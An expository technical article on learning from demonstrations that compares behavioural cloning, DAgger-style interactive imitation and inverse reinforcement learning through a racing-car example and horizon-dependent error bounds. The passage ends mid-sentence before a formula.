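# Learning rewards, cloning behaviour or querying the demonstrator: what each way of learning from demonstrations assumes

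## What the three methods are given and what they return

In learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, a machine learning system acquires a skill from examples of someone or something already using it. It is the main alternative to reinforcement learning (RL), where designers write a numerical score for good behaviour and the system learns by trial and error to raise it. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that score. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to capture in a formula. The field developed around cars and robots, but Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, treat training a small language model on a larger one's outputs as the same problem.

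A learner can learn from demonstrations in three main ways. In behavioural cloning, it copies recorded actions. In interactive imitation, it asks the demonstrator what to do in situations its own actions have led to. In inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), it infers the goal of the demonstrated behaviour and then pursues that goal.

### A car on a track

Suppose a car has to learn to drive laps. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here its position, heading and speed. An *action* is a steering angle at one moment. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state, including the effects of the tyres and any wet patches on the track. A *policy* gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *demonstrator* is the person or system the car learns from, here a human driver. Many papers say "expert", which implies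 skill that the demonstrator may not have; the theory of cloning in Foster and colleagues' paper allows any demonstrator, good or bad.

A *reward function* scores states and actions, say one point per metre of progress and minus a hundred for touching the barrier. The driver presumably cares about something like this, but the learner never observes it. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in one run; a lap of 100 seconds with ten steering decisions a second has H = 1,000. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to end, and the *return* of a policy π is the total reward it can expect over a run:

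$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\Big]$$

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference J(π_E) − J(π) the imitation gap, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner must make this gap small without knowing r, so it cannot directly measure how well it is doing.

The example is close to a real experiment described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). A human played Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, steering with an analog joystick while watching the game's images. The recording was a long list of pairs, each with an image and a joystick position.

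### Three learning problems

In cloning, the learner gets n recorded laps and picks, from a set Π of candidate policies, the one that makes the recorded steering most probable:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}$$

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. Training a driving program this way requires no car or track, and the loss is summed only over states that the human driver reached.

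Interactive imitation changes which states count. The learner drives, and the demonstrator names the right steering for the places where the learner's own driving leads:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\big[\ell(\pi(s), \pi_E(s))\big]$$

Here d^π is the distribution of states that π visits, and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the demonstrator. In the lecture slides *Imitation Learning*, Cevher (2023) points out that cloning minimises the same kind of penalty over the states the demonstrator visits, although the finished policy will have to act in the states it visits itself. Because d^π shifts whenever π changes, the learner cannot gather all its data in advance. It alternates between driving and retraining, as in DAgger, the best-known algorithm of this kind.

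Inverse RL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well as anyone could:

$$\text{find } \hat r \text{ such that } \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_h \hat r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \hat r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \; \text{ for every policy } \pi$$

A second step searches for a policy with a high return under that reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the formula, so every practical algorithm needs another rule for choosing among rewards. The formula also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal for some goal. If the driver is merely decent, there may be no useful solution, and Cevher's remedy is to relax the inequalities.

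### The comparison table

At ICML, a large machine learning conference, Yue and Le (2018), in *Imitation Learning*, a tutorial, compared the methods by what they take in and what they give back. Barnes, in *Introduction to Imitation Learning*, adapts the comparison for a university lecture. Its content, turned on its side, is this:

| | Behavioural cloning | Interactive imitation | Inverse RL |
|---|---|---|---|
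| Learns a policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learns a reward | No | No | Yes |
| Needs the environment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a demonstrator on call | No | Yes | No |
| Needs recorded demonstrations | Yes | Optional | Yes |

Despite the "No" at the top right, most people who use inverse RL do want a policy, and they get it from the second step. That step is one reason for the "Yes" under environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that inverse RL, unlike cloning, assumes online interaction for a final round of reinforcement learning. In the usual method, as Barnes describes it, the learner also needs the environment earlier, because it repeatedly trains a policy for its current guess at the reward, compares the resulting runs with the recordings and adjusts the guess.

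Swamy and colleagues trace these requirements back to the imitation gap itself. Let Q^π(s,a) be the value function, the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The gap then has three equivalent forms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_h Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s_h)} Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,a)\Big] \\
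&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E(s_h)} Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a_h)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

A learner needs recorded laps to estimate the first term of the top line and its own laps to estimate the second. Inverse RL has the same requirements. In the middle line, every state comes from the recordings and the learner only adds the action its policy would take there, so an offline method such as cloning can use it. The bottom line evaluates the demonstrator's choice in states the learner reached, so estimating it requires both a running car and a driver who answers questions.

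None of the lines can be used directly, because r and Q are unknown. Swamy and colleagues therefore have the learner guard against the worst candidate in some class of functions. They note that the class needed for the middle line can be far more complex than a class of rewards, because Q^π depends on the dynamics and on the policy the learner is trying out.

### What "access to the environment" can mean

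The weakest form of environment access is plain rollouts, in which the learner submits a policy and the car starts on the grid and drives until the run ends. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a local simulator, which can restart from any state that an earlier run has reached, and a generative model, which returns a next state for any state and action the learner names, visited or not. The strongest form is known dynamics, where the learner has the transition probabilities and can calculate where a policy leads without sampling.

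A real track offers only plain rollouts, because nobody can put a car back into the middle of a skid at 140 km/h. Each run takes time, wears the tyres and occasionally wrecks a car. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost and danger of such exploration as a reason to prefer demonstrations. Runs in a simulator are cheap and safe, but somebody has to build the simulator, and a policy optimised against a faulty model tends to exploit the faults.

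Being able to reset helps considerably. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) tests a standard RL algorithm on a small benchmark in which a weak car has to get up a hill. The version that could restart from chosen states early in training soon overtook the one that could not, and it stayed ahead in tests without resets.

Inverse RL can need far fewer interactions if the learner can start runs from states in the demonstrations. With two actions per step, there are 2^H possible action sequences over a horizon of H steps, and a learner that always begins at the initial state may have to try a large share of them before it finds one that earns a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, in the worst case, traditional inverse RL needs a number of interactions exponential in the horizon. Starting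 from demonstrated states reduces the number per iteration to a polynomial, but the learner's errors may then grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case. The paper therefore recommends an algorithm that mixes the two kinds of start.

Some work in inverse RL has assumed a generative model. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops that assumption. Its learner explores an unfamiliar environment and also queries the demonstrator's policy. So the "No" under "demonstrator on call" in the inverse RL column means that the method doesn't need one, though some versions use one.

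### What "access to the demonstrator" can mean

Recordings are the cheapest form. The driver drives as usual, perhaps years before anyone thinks of training a machine on the logs.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) explains why labels on request take more effort than recorded ones. A driver who reviews the learner's whole lap and says what the right steering would have been at each step does more work than a driver who just drives a lap. H questions about single states can replace one such review, so a single question takes at least 1/H of the review's effort, and therefore more than one state-action pair from a recording. Li and Zhang call the ratio of effort per answer to effort per recorded pair C, with C ≥ 1 depending on the application. On the track with H = 1,000, ten recorded laps provide 10,000 pairs. At C = 3, the same effort yields about 3,300 answers,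 so the questions should be about states that matter.

Labelling is also awkward for people, because someone who turns the wheel while another policy drives the car gets no feedback from the turn. *HG-DAgger* (2018) assumes that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control. The human watches, takes over when the car gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and returns control, and only these recoveries enter the training data. Li and Zhang concede that a short correction may take less effort than answering a separate question about every state in it. But as *TimelyDAgger* (2026) observes, the supervisor has to monitor the system continuously and react in time. Other methods let the robot decide when to ask for help, for instance when several trained policies disagree about the next action.

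*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) describes a minimal kind of takeover, in which the demonstrator acts for just one step from a state the learner picks, and the learner sees only the resulting state. The paper treats even this as a much stronger form of access than recordings.

A simulator and a driver mostly can't replace each other, however good the simulator or patient the driver. A simulator contains no information about what the driver wants. A driver can answer any question about any corner, but nobody knows which questions to ask until somebody runs the learner's policy. More recordings of good driving mostly add examples from the middle of the road, and they don't show what to do after the small mistakes that can compound over a lap.

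*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the kinds of access in environments with finitely many states and a fixed number N of demonstrated runs. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, knowing the dynamics reduces the worst-case gap by a factor of at least √H. Querying the demonstrator while the learner makes N runs of its own does not improve the worst case. Interactive methods do much better in easier environments, but the result shows that the two kinds of access supply different information.

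### Matching the return, matching the actions

Suppose a driver passes a cone on the track on the left half the time and on the right half the time, with the same return either way. A learner that always goes left matches the driver's return but not the driver's distribution of actions. Viano and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction. Cloning and DAgger are meant to imitate the full distribution of actions, and matching the return follows from that. Methods that learn a reward or a value function are meant to recover only enough to match the return, which may be easier when the demonstrations contain arbitrary choices.

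A policy can also come close to the driver's actions without coming close to the driver's return. Reproducing the actions exactly gives the same return under every reward function, but if the copy is only nearly exact, one wrong turn of the wheel beside a cliff lowers the return more than a thousand small deviations on a straight. A guarantee of matching the return covers only some set of reward functions, and it no longer holds if that set leaves out what the driver really cares about. Matching the return is the right goal for someone who wants fast laps, while someone who wants realistic human drivers for a traffic simulation needs to match the actions, including the driver's behaviour at the cone.

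### Realisability and class size

Each method searches a set of candidates, and nearly every guarantee in this field assumes that the set contains the right one, an assumption called *realisability*. For cloning, it means that the demonstrator's policy is in Π. Methods built on values assume instead that their class contains the demonstrator's value function, and one can likewise assume that a class of rewards contains the demonstrator's reward. One of these assumptions can hold while another fails. For example, a small network learning from a large one often cannot represent the larger network's policy, and past some point more data will not help it copy that policy. Viano and colleagues show that in several natural settings the value function is much easier to represent than the policy.

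*Class size* is the number of candidates, and it enters the bounds through its logarithm. The reason is short enough to give in full for a demonstrator who never varies. Call a candidate policy bad if it would steer differently from the driver somewhere in more than a fraction ε of the driver's laps. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with all n recorded laps is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any bad one agrees with all the recordings is at most |Π|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

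$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

which has the same form as the bound on cloning's error rate in Foster and colleagues' paper. With δ = 0.05 and a target of ε = 0.01, a thousand candidates call for about 990 laps and a million candidates for about 1,680. A thousandfold larger class does not even double the bill. Neural networks come in infinite families, so theorists put another measure of complexity in place of log |Π|, but it plays the same part.

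### "Statistically easier"

Yue and Le's tutorial says that inverse RL assumes the reward is "statistically easier" to learn than the policy, meaning that it takes fewer demonstrations (here, recorded laps) to find a good reward than to find a good policy directly.

The number of candidate rewards and policies suggests why that might be so. Suppose the track reward has two weights, one for progress and one for touching the barrier, each with a hundred possible settings. That makes 10,000 possible rewards, and the logarithm of that number is about 9. A policy that chooses left, right or straight on at each of 1,000 points of the track is one of 3^1,000, whose logarithm is about 1,100. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point about driving across a city, where a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs is shorter than a list of turns and easier to apply to other drives.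 *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests deciding, before choosing a method, whether the reward or the policy is the more parsimonious description of the behaviour. The counts alone don't show how many demonstrations each method needs, because the argument assumes that the logarithmic bound carries over to rewards and that the learner can turn a reward into driving.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls inverse RL a double-edged sword because it can learn from fewer demonstrations but has to solve a computationally demanding RL problem repeatedly. In the slides, Cevher criticises inverse RL for "poor sample complexity", which seems to contradict Yue and Le's assumption, but doesn't specify which samples. If these are steps in the environment, the criticism is fair and the two statements are compatible, since inverse RL would need fewer demonstrations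 but more interaction and computing time. That would suit a team with a fast simulator and a racing driver who has only one hour to spare.

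## The case for cloning recorded demonstrations

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the field back to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network that used behavioural cloning to steer a Carnegie Mellon vehicle on real roads in the late 1980s. The network took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and returned a steering angle. According to Barnes, it needed about five minutes of human driving for each type of road.

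The procedure has changed little since. The class Π of candidate policies is now usually every setting of one neural network's weights, and an optimiser searches it for the policy with the lowest loss on the recordings. The designer checks the policy's loss on runs held back from training before letting it act.

Cloning usually uses the log loss, log 1/π(a|s). The loss at a step is 0.1 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If the action is a continuous steering angle, the network can output the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, and minimising the log loss is then ordinary least-squares regression.

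### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

The held-out check covers only states that the demonstrator reached. Once the policy drives, its own steering determines which states it reaches next. Bagnell gives an example from the racing game Super Tux Kart, in which a linear regression predicted steering angles from screen images. The regression did about as well on held-out images as on training images, so it was not overfitting. Yet the kart fell off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this. A slight steering error moved the kart away from the middle of the road, where the next image looked unlike most of the training images, and this made a second, larger error more likely.

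Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, expressed this worry as a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The bound is easiest to derive when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the states the demonstrator visits, averaged over the H steps of a run.

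1. Write ε_h for the chance that the learner would choose a wrong action at step h of a demonstrator's run. The average of these chances is ε, so their sum is Hε.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done and has met the same states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step h is therefore at most ε_h.
3. Adding up over the steps, the chance of any mistake in a run is at most Hε.
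4. After a mistake the learner may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and nothing limits how badly it acts there. It can lose all the remaining reward, which is at most H.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{H\varepsilon}_{\text{chance of a mistake}} \times \underbrace{H}_{\text{cost of a mistake}} = H^2\varepsilon$$

A program that labels H photographs makes only Hε mistakes, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't change the next one.

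In a simple example, a car earns one point for every step it stays on the track, and any wrong turn sends it over the barrier, where it earns nothing until the run ends. At each step on the track, it makes a wrong turn with probability 0.001. It loses 0.055 points on average over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100, so a run ten times as long loses nearly ninety times as many points. If the car could return to the track immediately after every mistake, it would lose about 0.01 points over 10 steps and 0.1 over 100.

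Those 4.9 points are about half of H²ε, which is 10 here, but a learner can also lose the full 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the formula for an example from the earlier paper, and it fits a learner that makes all its mistakes at the start. On the track, this would be a car that takes the first turn wrongly in 10% of runs and drives perfectly in the others. Its error rate averaged over 100 decisions is again 0.001, but it loses all 100 points in one run out of ten, so its average loss is exactly 10.

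The same problem occurs with text, as in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues also cite. A program learns to predict each symbol in a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous symbol, but afterwards it uses its own last output. If there are only two possible symbols, one error can make every later prediction wrong until a second error flips the sequence back. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 symbols, the expected number of mistakes is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors stayed independent.

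Bagnell suggests reading H in these bounds as the time over which one mistake can still do harm, rather than as the literal number of decisions. A car that drifts back to the middle of the road within two seconds has a short effective horizon even in a race of several hours.

### Judging whole runs

For more than a decade, the standard theoretical argument against cloning, and for methods that need more access, was that cloning's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues answer this argument without overturning the theorem behind it, which is that a given ε can lead to a loss of H²ε. They study how large ε, and the chance of making any mistake at all, can be once the learner has fitted n complete runs.

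Their main result has four conditions. The learner minimises the log loss, the demonstrator is deterministic, Π contains the demonstrator's policy, and one policy serves for all time steps. With constants and the failure probability dropped, the regret, which is another name for the imitation gap, then changes as follows when rewards can arrive at every step:

$$\text{step by step: } \; \frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{whole runs: } \; \frac{H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

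The earlier counting argument for class size proves the simplest case. With high probability, every candidate that agrees with all n recorded laps departs from the driver in at most a fraction log|Π|/n of new laps. The loss on a lap with a departure is at most the horizon H, so the expected loss is at most H·log|Π|/n, and the horizon enters this bound only once.

The older calculation starts from the same recordings but first bounds the average error per step, ε, by log|Π|/n. This bound is close only if the mistakes bunch together, so that a lap with any mistake is wrong nearly all the way round. The calculation then multiplies ε by H to bound the chance of a mistake in a lap, which is close only if the mistakes are spread out, one to a lap. No policy can meet both conditions, so the two steps together overestimate the chance of a mistake, and this produces the extra factor of H.

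The car that takes the first turn wrongly in one run out of ten is a valid example of the harm a given ε allows. But a deterministic candidate with this fault would be chosen only if it agreed with the driver in all 1,000 recorded runs, and the chance of that is 0.9^1,000, or about 10^(−46). The fault is easy to detect because it appears in a tenth of runs, even though the error rate per step is small.

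The choice of loss matters for neural networks, which usually output probabilities. The probability of a whole run under a policy is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so minimising the summed log loss also selects the candidate that makes the complete recorded runs most probable, without a model of the environment's dynamics. A policy that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps completes the run without a mistake only 37% of the time. To reach 98%, it would need a probability of about 0.9998 at every step.

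This also means the loss bounds how often the policy departs from the demonstrator. Let L be the expected log loss of a policy over one complete run of a deterministic demonstrator. The chance that the policy takes the demonstrator's action at every step is at least e^(−L), so the chance of any departure is at most L. If L is 0.02, the policy departs from the demonstrator in at most 2% of runs. A team can estimate L from held-out recordings without driving the car, though an estimate from a small set can miss rare, serious mistakes.

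A direct guarantee on L would fail, because the expected log loss is infinite if a candidate gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes once in a million runs. Foster and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two distributions over complete runs in another way, with the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\tau} \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

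Here τ is a complete run, P(τ) is its probability when the learner acts, and Q(τ) is its probability when the demonstrator acts. By a standard result on maximum likelihood, the distance between the chosen policy and the demonstrator is of order log|Π|/n, with no explicit dependence on H. A deterministic demonstrator could never produce a run in which the learner departs from it, so Q(τ) is zero for such a run and all of P(τ) counts towards the distance. The probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator is therefore at most this distance.

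### The bound in numbers

Suppose H = 100, log|Π| = 20 and n = 1,000. The old bound is 100² × 20/1,000 = 200. Since no policy can earn more than 100, a guarantee of losing at most 200 is useless. The new bound is 100 × 20/1,000 = 2, so if the demonstrator earns the maximum, the copy still earns about 98. The team would have to record 100,000 runs to lower the old bound to 2.

Some tasks give a reward only once, such as one point for finishing. To cover these tasks, Foster and colleagues state their bound in the general form R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward possible in a run. When R = 1, the horizon no longer appears in the bound. In the example, the loss is then at most 0.02, or two failures in a hundred attempts, whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 10,000.

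These bounds are on the number of complete runs, so longer runs require more recording time. A thousand 100-second laps take nearly 28 hours to drive, and a thousand 200-second laps take about 56.

The value of 20 for log|Π| is also optimistically low. It corresponds to about 485 million candidate policies, which is tiny for a neural network. If a network has a million weights and stores each in 16 bits, log|Π| is about 11 million, and with 1,000 runs both bounds are too large to be informative. Finer measures of complexity can do better than counting bits, but the practical value of the result is in showing how the loss grows as runs get longer. If the policy class and the number of runs stay the same, making each run ten times longer should multiply the loss by ten under dense rewards, rather than by a hundred as people had expected.

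### Why questions may not help

DAgger and other interactive methods are well regarded largely because they avoid the quadratic bound. If cloning avoids it too, querying the demonstrator may not improve on cloning. Foster and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of order H/n for any algorithm, with or without queries.

A rare wet day shows why. Suppose it rains on one run in n, and the learner has n runs to learn from. When the track is dry, both candidate policies do the same thing. When it is wet, one keeps to the inside line and the other to the outside line, and only the driver's line earns a point per step. The chance that all n runs are dry is about 37%. In that case the recordings contain nothing about rain. A learner that drives the n runs itself and asks the driver a question at every step fares no better, because all its questions are about a dry track. It can only guess, and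 on the next wet run it loses half of H on average. Multiplied together, the expected loss is at least

$$0.37 \times \frac{1}{n} \times \frac{H}{2} \approx 0.18\,\frac{H}{n}$$

With two candidates, log|Π| is 0.69, so cloning guarantees a loss of order 0.69·H/n, which matches the loss in the example up to a constant factor. The example also doesn't depend on mistakes being hard to undo. A car on the wrong line loses one point and could move to the correct line at the next step if it knew which one that was. The learner lacks information about wet tracks, which are rare, and it can't ask about one until it reaches one.

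A lower bound of this kind covers only the worst case. Interaction may still help a great deal when the environment or the policy class has more structure, as is common. But anyone arguing for querying the demonstrator now has to name the structure they rely on, because the length of the task is no longer enough to support the argument.

### Random demonstrators and separate policies

The result depends heavily on two of the four conditions, one of which is that the demonstrator is deterministic. Suppose a driver tosses a coin before each lap to choose between the inside and the outside line. The inside line earns 100 points and the outside line none, but the driver doesn't care. Cloning this driver means estimating how often they go inside. With 1,000 recorded laps, the estimate will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, which changes the expected return by 1.6 points. Recording four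 times as many laps would halve this error, whereas with a deterministic demonstrator it would cut the bound to a quarter.

In terms of the Hellinger distance, a random demonstrator and its copy can produce the same runs with slightly different frequencies. No single run gives the difference away. The difference in return is then bounded by the distance itself and no longer by its square, so the worst-case regret is of order

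$$H \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

With the earlier numbers this is about 14, much worse than 2 but still a usable guarantee. Foster and colleagues also give a sharper version, in which the leading term depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices change the return. Randomness therefore harms cloning mainly when it has a large effect on the return. If the options are equally good, as for the driver at the cone, the choice adds nothing to the leading term and the faster rate applies again.

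The other condition is that all steps share one policy. A designer could instead train a separate policy for each step. If each comes from a class of size |Π₁|, there are |Π₁|^H combinations, and the logarithm of that number is H·log|Π₁|. The new bound then becomes H²·log|Π₁|/n, which is quadratic in H again. For 100 steps, with a logarithm of 20 for each, the guarantee is again a useless 200. The bound grows this way because what the learner learns about corners at step 40 no longer helps it with corners at step 41. Here queries can restore linear growth, provided the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss.

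This exception also explains why older results looked so bad for cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a different rule at every time step, and their worst case does grow with the square of the horizon. In modern practice, though, one network usually steers the car with the same weights at every step of the lap.

### Tests with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in two standard reinforcement learning environments. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk without falling over, and its actions are continuous torques at the joints. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, the player chooses from a small set of joystick moves. In each environment, they used a trained neural network as the demonstrator, trained a second network on its recorded runs using the log loss, and measured how far the second network's return fell short of the demonstrator's. They repeated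 this for different numbers of recorded runs and different horizons.

In Walker2d, the shortfall for a given number of runs did not depend on the horizon, and in Beamrider it shrank a little as the horizon grew. The general bound predicts this when the range of the total reward stays fixed. If errors compounded as the quadratic bound allows, the shortfall should have climbed steeply with the horizon.

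Walker2d is a reasonable place to look for compounding errors because a fall ends the run. Still, two environments can't establish much about the worst case, and some of the flatness may come from tasks in which small errors matter little. The demonstrators also suited the method because they were networks with the same architecture as the learner, which could therefore represent their policies by definition. This met one of the theory's conditions almost automatically, but the condition isn't assured when the demonstrator is a human driver.

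The third test was on text generation, where the policy picks one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The policy had to generate strings of correctly nested brackets, an artificial language that suits the question because one misplaced bracket can make the whole string invalid, much as one wrong turn into the barrier ends the car's lap. Foster and colleagues present these results, too, as support for the practical relevance of their theory. Bracket strings differ greatly from ordinary prose, though, where a clumsy word seldom ruins later sentences.

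### What the case rests on

Realisability is the most doubtful of the conditions. Bagnell, writing nine years before Foster and colleagues, called the assumption "generally far too strict" and reported that algorithms relying on it tend to perform poorly. The racing kart example supports this view. If the linear predictor had been able to reproduce a deterministic driver's steering, more data would have helped, because the bound falls in proportion to 1/n. Yet the kart kept falling off the track even with more data. Bagnell considers a linear predictor perfectly adequate for the game, and it did learn to stay on the track when the driver's corrections were added during training. A linear rule therefore seems to have been good enough to drive with but unable to copy this driver exactly, as cloning requires.

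The best reply is to make the class of policies bigger, since adding many candidates requires few extra recordings. Deep learning has more or less done this since ALVINN. A bigger class does not help if the policy has to run on a small computer, or if the recordings leave out something the driver could see.

The proof also treats any two actions as either the same or different, which fits joystick moves and words. It fits steering angles less well, because a cloned policy will never match an angle exactly and can work only if small errors have small effects.

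The practical case for starting with cloning is strong. A team that has recordings can train a policy within a week, using standard software and without further access to a car, a simulator or the driver. If the policy drives well enough, the team needs no other method. If it doesn't, it is still a sensible starting point for the other methods, and the places where it crashes indicate what kind of access would be worth getting.

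For the same reasons, cloning is the usual first step in teaching a language model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict each answer token by token. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the log loss summed over the answer. One network handles every position, so the shared-policy condition also holds. If a grader marks each answer right or wrong, the total reward is at most 1, and the bound grows with answer length only to the extent that longer answers make the policy harder to learn.

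A deterministic demonstrator is harder to find. A stronger model that always outputs its most probable token is deterministic, but human writers differ from one another, and models usually sample their tokens at random. For text from human writers or sampled models, only the slower rate is guaranteed in general, unless the random choices change only the wording and not the grade.

A language model writing a single answer needs no simulator, because its environment only adds each new token to the text. Recorded answers still save time during training. Generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand sequential steps, but a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, can compute the loss on a recorded answer of that length in one parallel pass. The people who write the answers can also finish before training starts. When the model has to use websites, run code or talk to customers, its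 actions can break systems or lead customers to complain, and recordings let it learn without interacting with them.

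## The case for querying the demonstrator during training

The racing kart's recordings rarely showed how to get back from the edge of the track. Interactive imitation collects such missing examples on purpose.

### One policy for each step

The simplest method, the Forward algorithm, trains a separate policy for each step of a run. The learner collects starting states, queries the demonstrator for the right action in each, and fits a policy π₁ to the answers. It then runs π₁ for one step from new starting states, queries the demonstrator about the states it reaches, and fits π₂. Next it runs π₁ followed by π₂, queries the demonstrator again, and fits π₃, and so on up to step H.

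The 39 earlier policies are fixed by the time the learner trains π₄₀, so the states it asks the demonstrator about have the same distribution as the states π₄₀ will encounter in use. This avoids the mismatch that occurs in cloning. But a lap of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and the car can't finish a lap on its own until the last one is ready. Ross and colleagues call the method impractical for long runs and propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) instead.

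### DAgger

DAgger uses one policy for the whole run and improves it in rounds:

1. Record the demonstrator driving and fit a first policy to the recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive, and note every state it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Fit a new policy to the whole collection and go back to step 2.
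6. After N rounds, test the policies and keep the best one.

The learner's driving determines which states enter the data, and the demonstrator supplies the action recorded for each one. In early rounds, the designer can also give the demonstrator's action some probability of taking effect at each step. Otherwise, a poor first policy may fill the data with states that later policies never visit.

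In the kart experiment, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did, using the same kind of linear policy that had failed under cloning. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on the platform game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The cloned Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no example of getting free. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to escape.

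### Why the rounds lead to a good policy

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i, and only then does it learn the loss function for that round:

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(\pi(s), \pi_E(s))\big]$$

This is the error a policy π would make in the states that π_i visits. In this theory, *regret* is the learner's average loss over N rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret, γ_N, shrinks to zero as N grows, however the loss changes between rounds.

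DAgger's retraining step picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all the rounds so far, a strategy known as follow-the-leader. According to lecture slides by Kakade and Sun, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, its regret shrinks roughly as (log N)/N if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no flat bottom. It follows that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_\Pi + \gamma_N$$

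where ε_Π is the average loss of the best single policy in the class Π. Each term on the left is one policy's error in the states that it reaches itself. At least one of the terms is no larger than their average, so at least one of the N policies has an error of at most ε_Π + γ_N on its own runs.

This argument doesn't require Π to contain the demonstrator's policy. A linear steering rule that can't copy the driver still has a useful guarantee if it can do fairly well in the states that come up, which fits what happened with the kart. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so the proof doesn't strictly cover most policies in use today. The guarantee is also weak when ε_Π is large. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that the bounds assume an achievable loss in the visited states and do not guarantee good performance from finite data.

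### What a wrong action costs

A low error rate matters more in some tasks than in others. *Recoverability*, written μ, is the largest loss in total reward from one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\Big[Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big]$$

To see how μ enters the bound, suppose the learner controls the first t steps of a run and the demonstrator controls the rest. Handing over one step later changes nothing if the learner's extra action is right, and adds at most μ to the loss if it is wrong. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes H such changes. If ε is the learner's error rate in the states it visits, the total loss is at most μHε, compared with H²ε in the older analysis of cloning.

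When Π contains a deterministic demonstrator's policy, n runs with an answer at every step bring ε down to about log|Π|/n. With constants dropped, the guarantee as Foster and colleagues state it is

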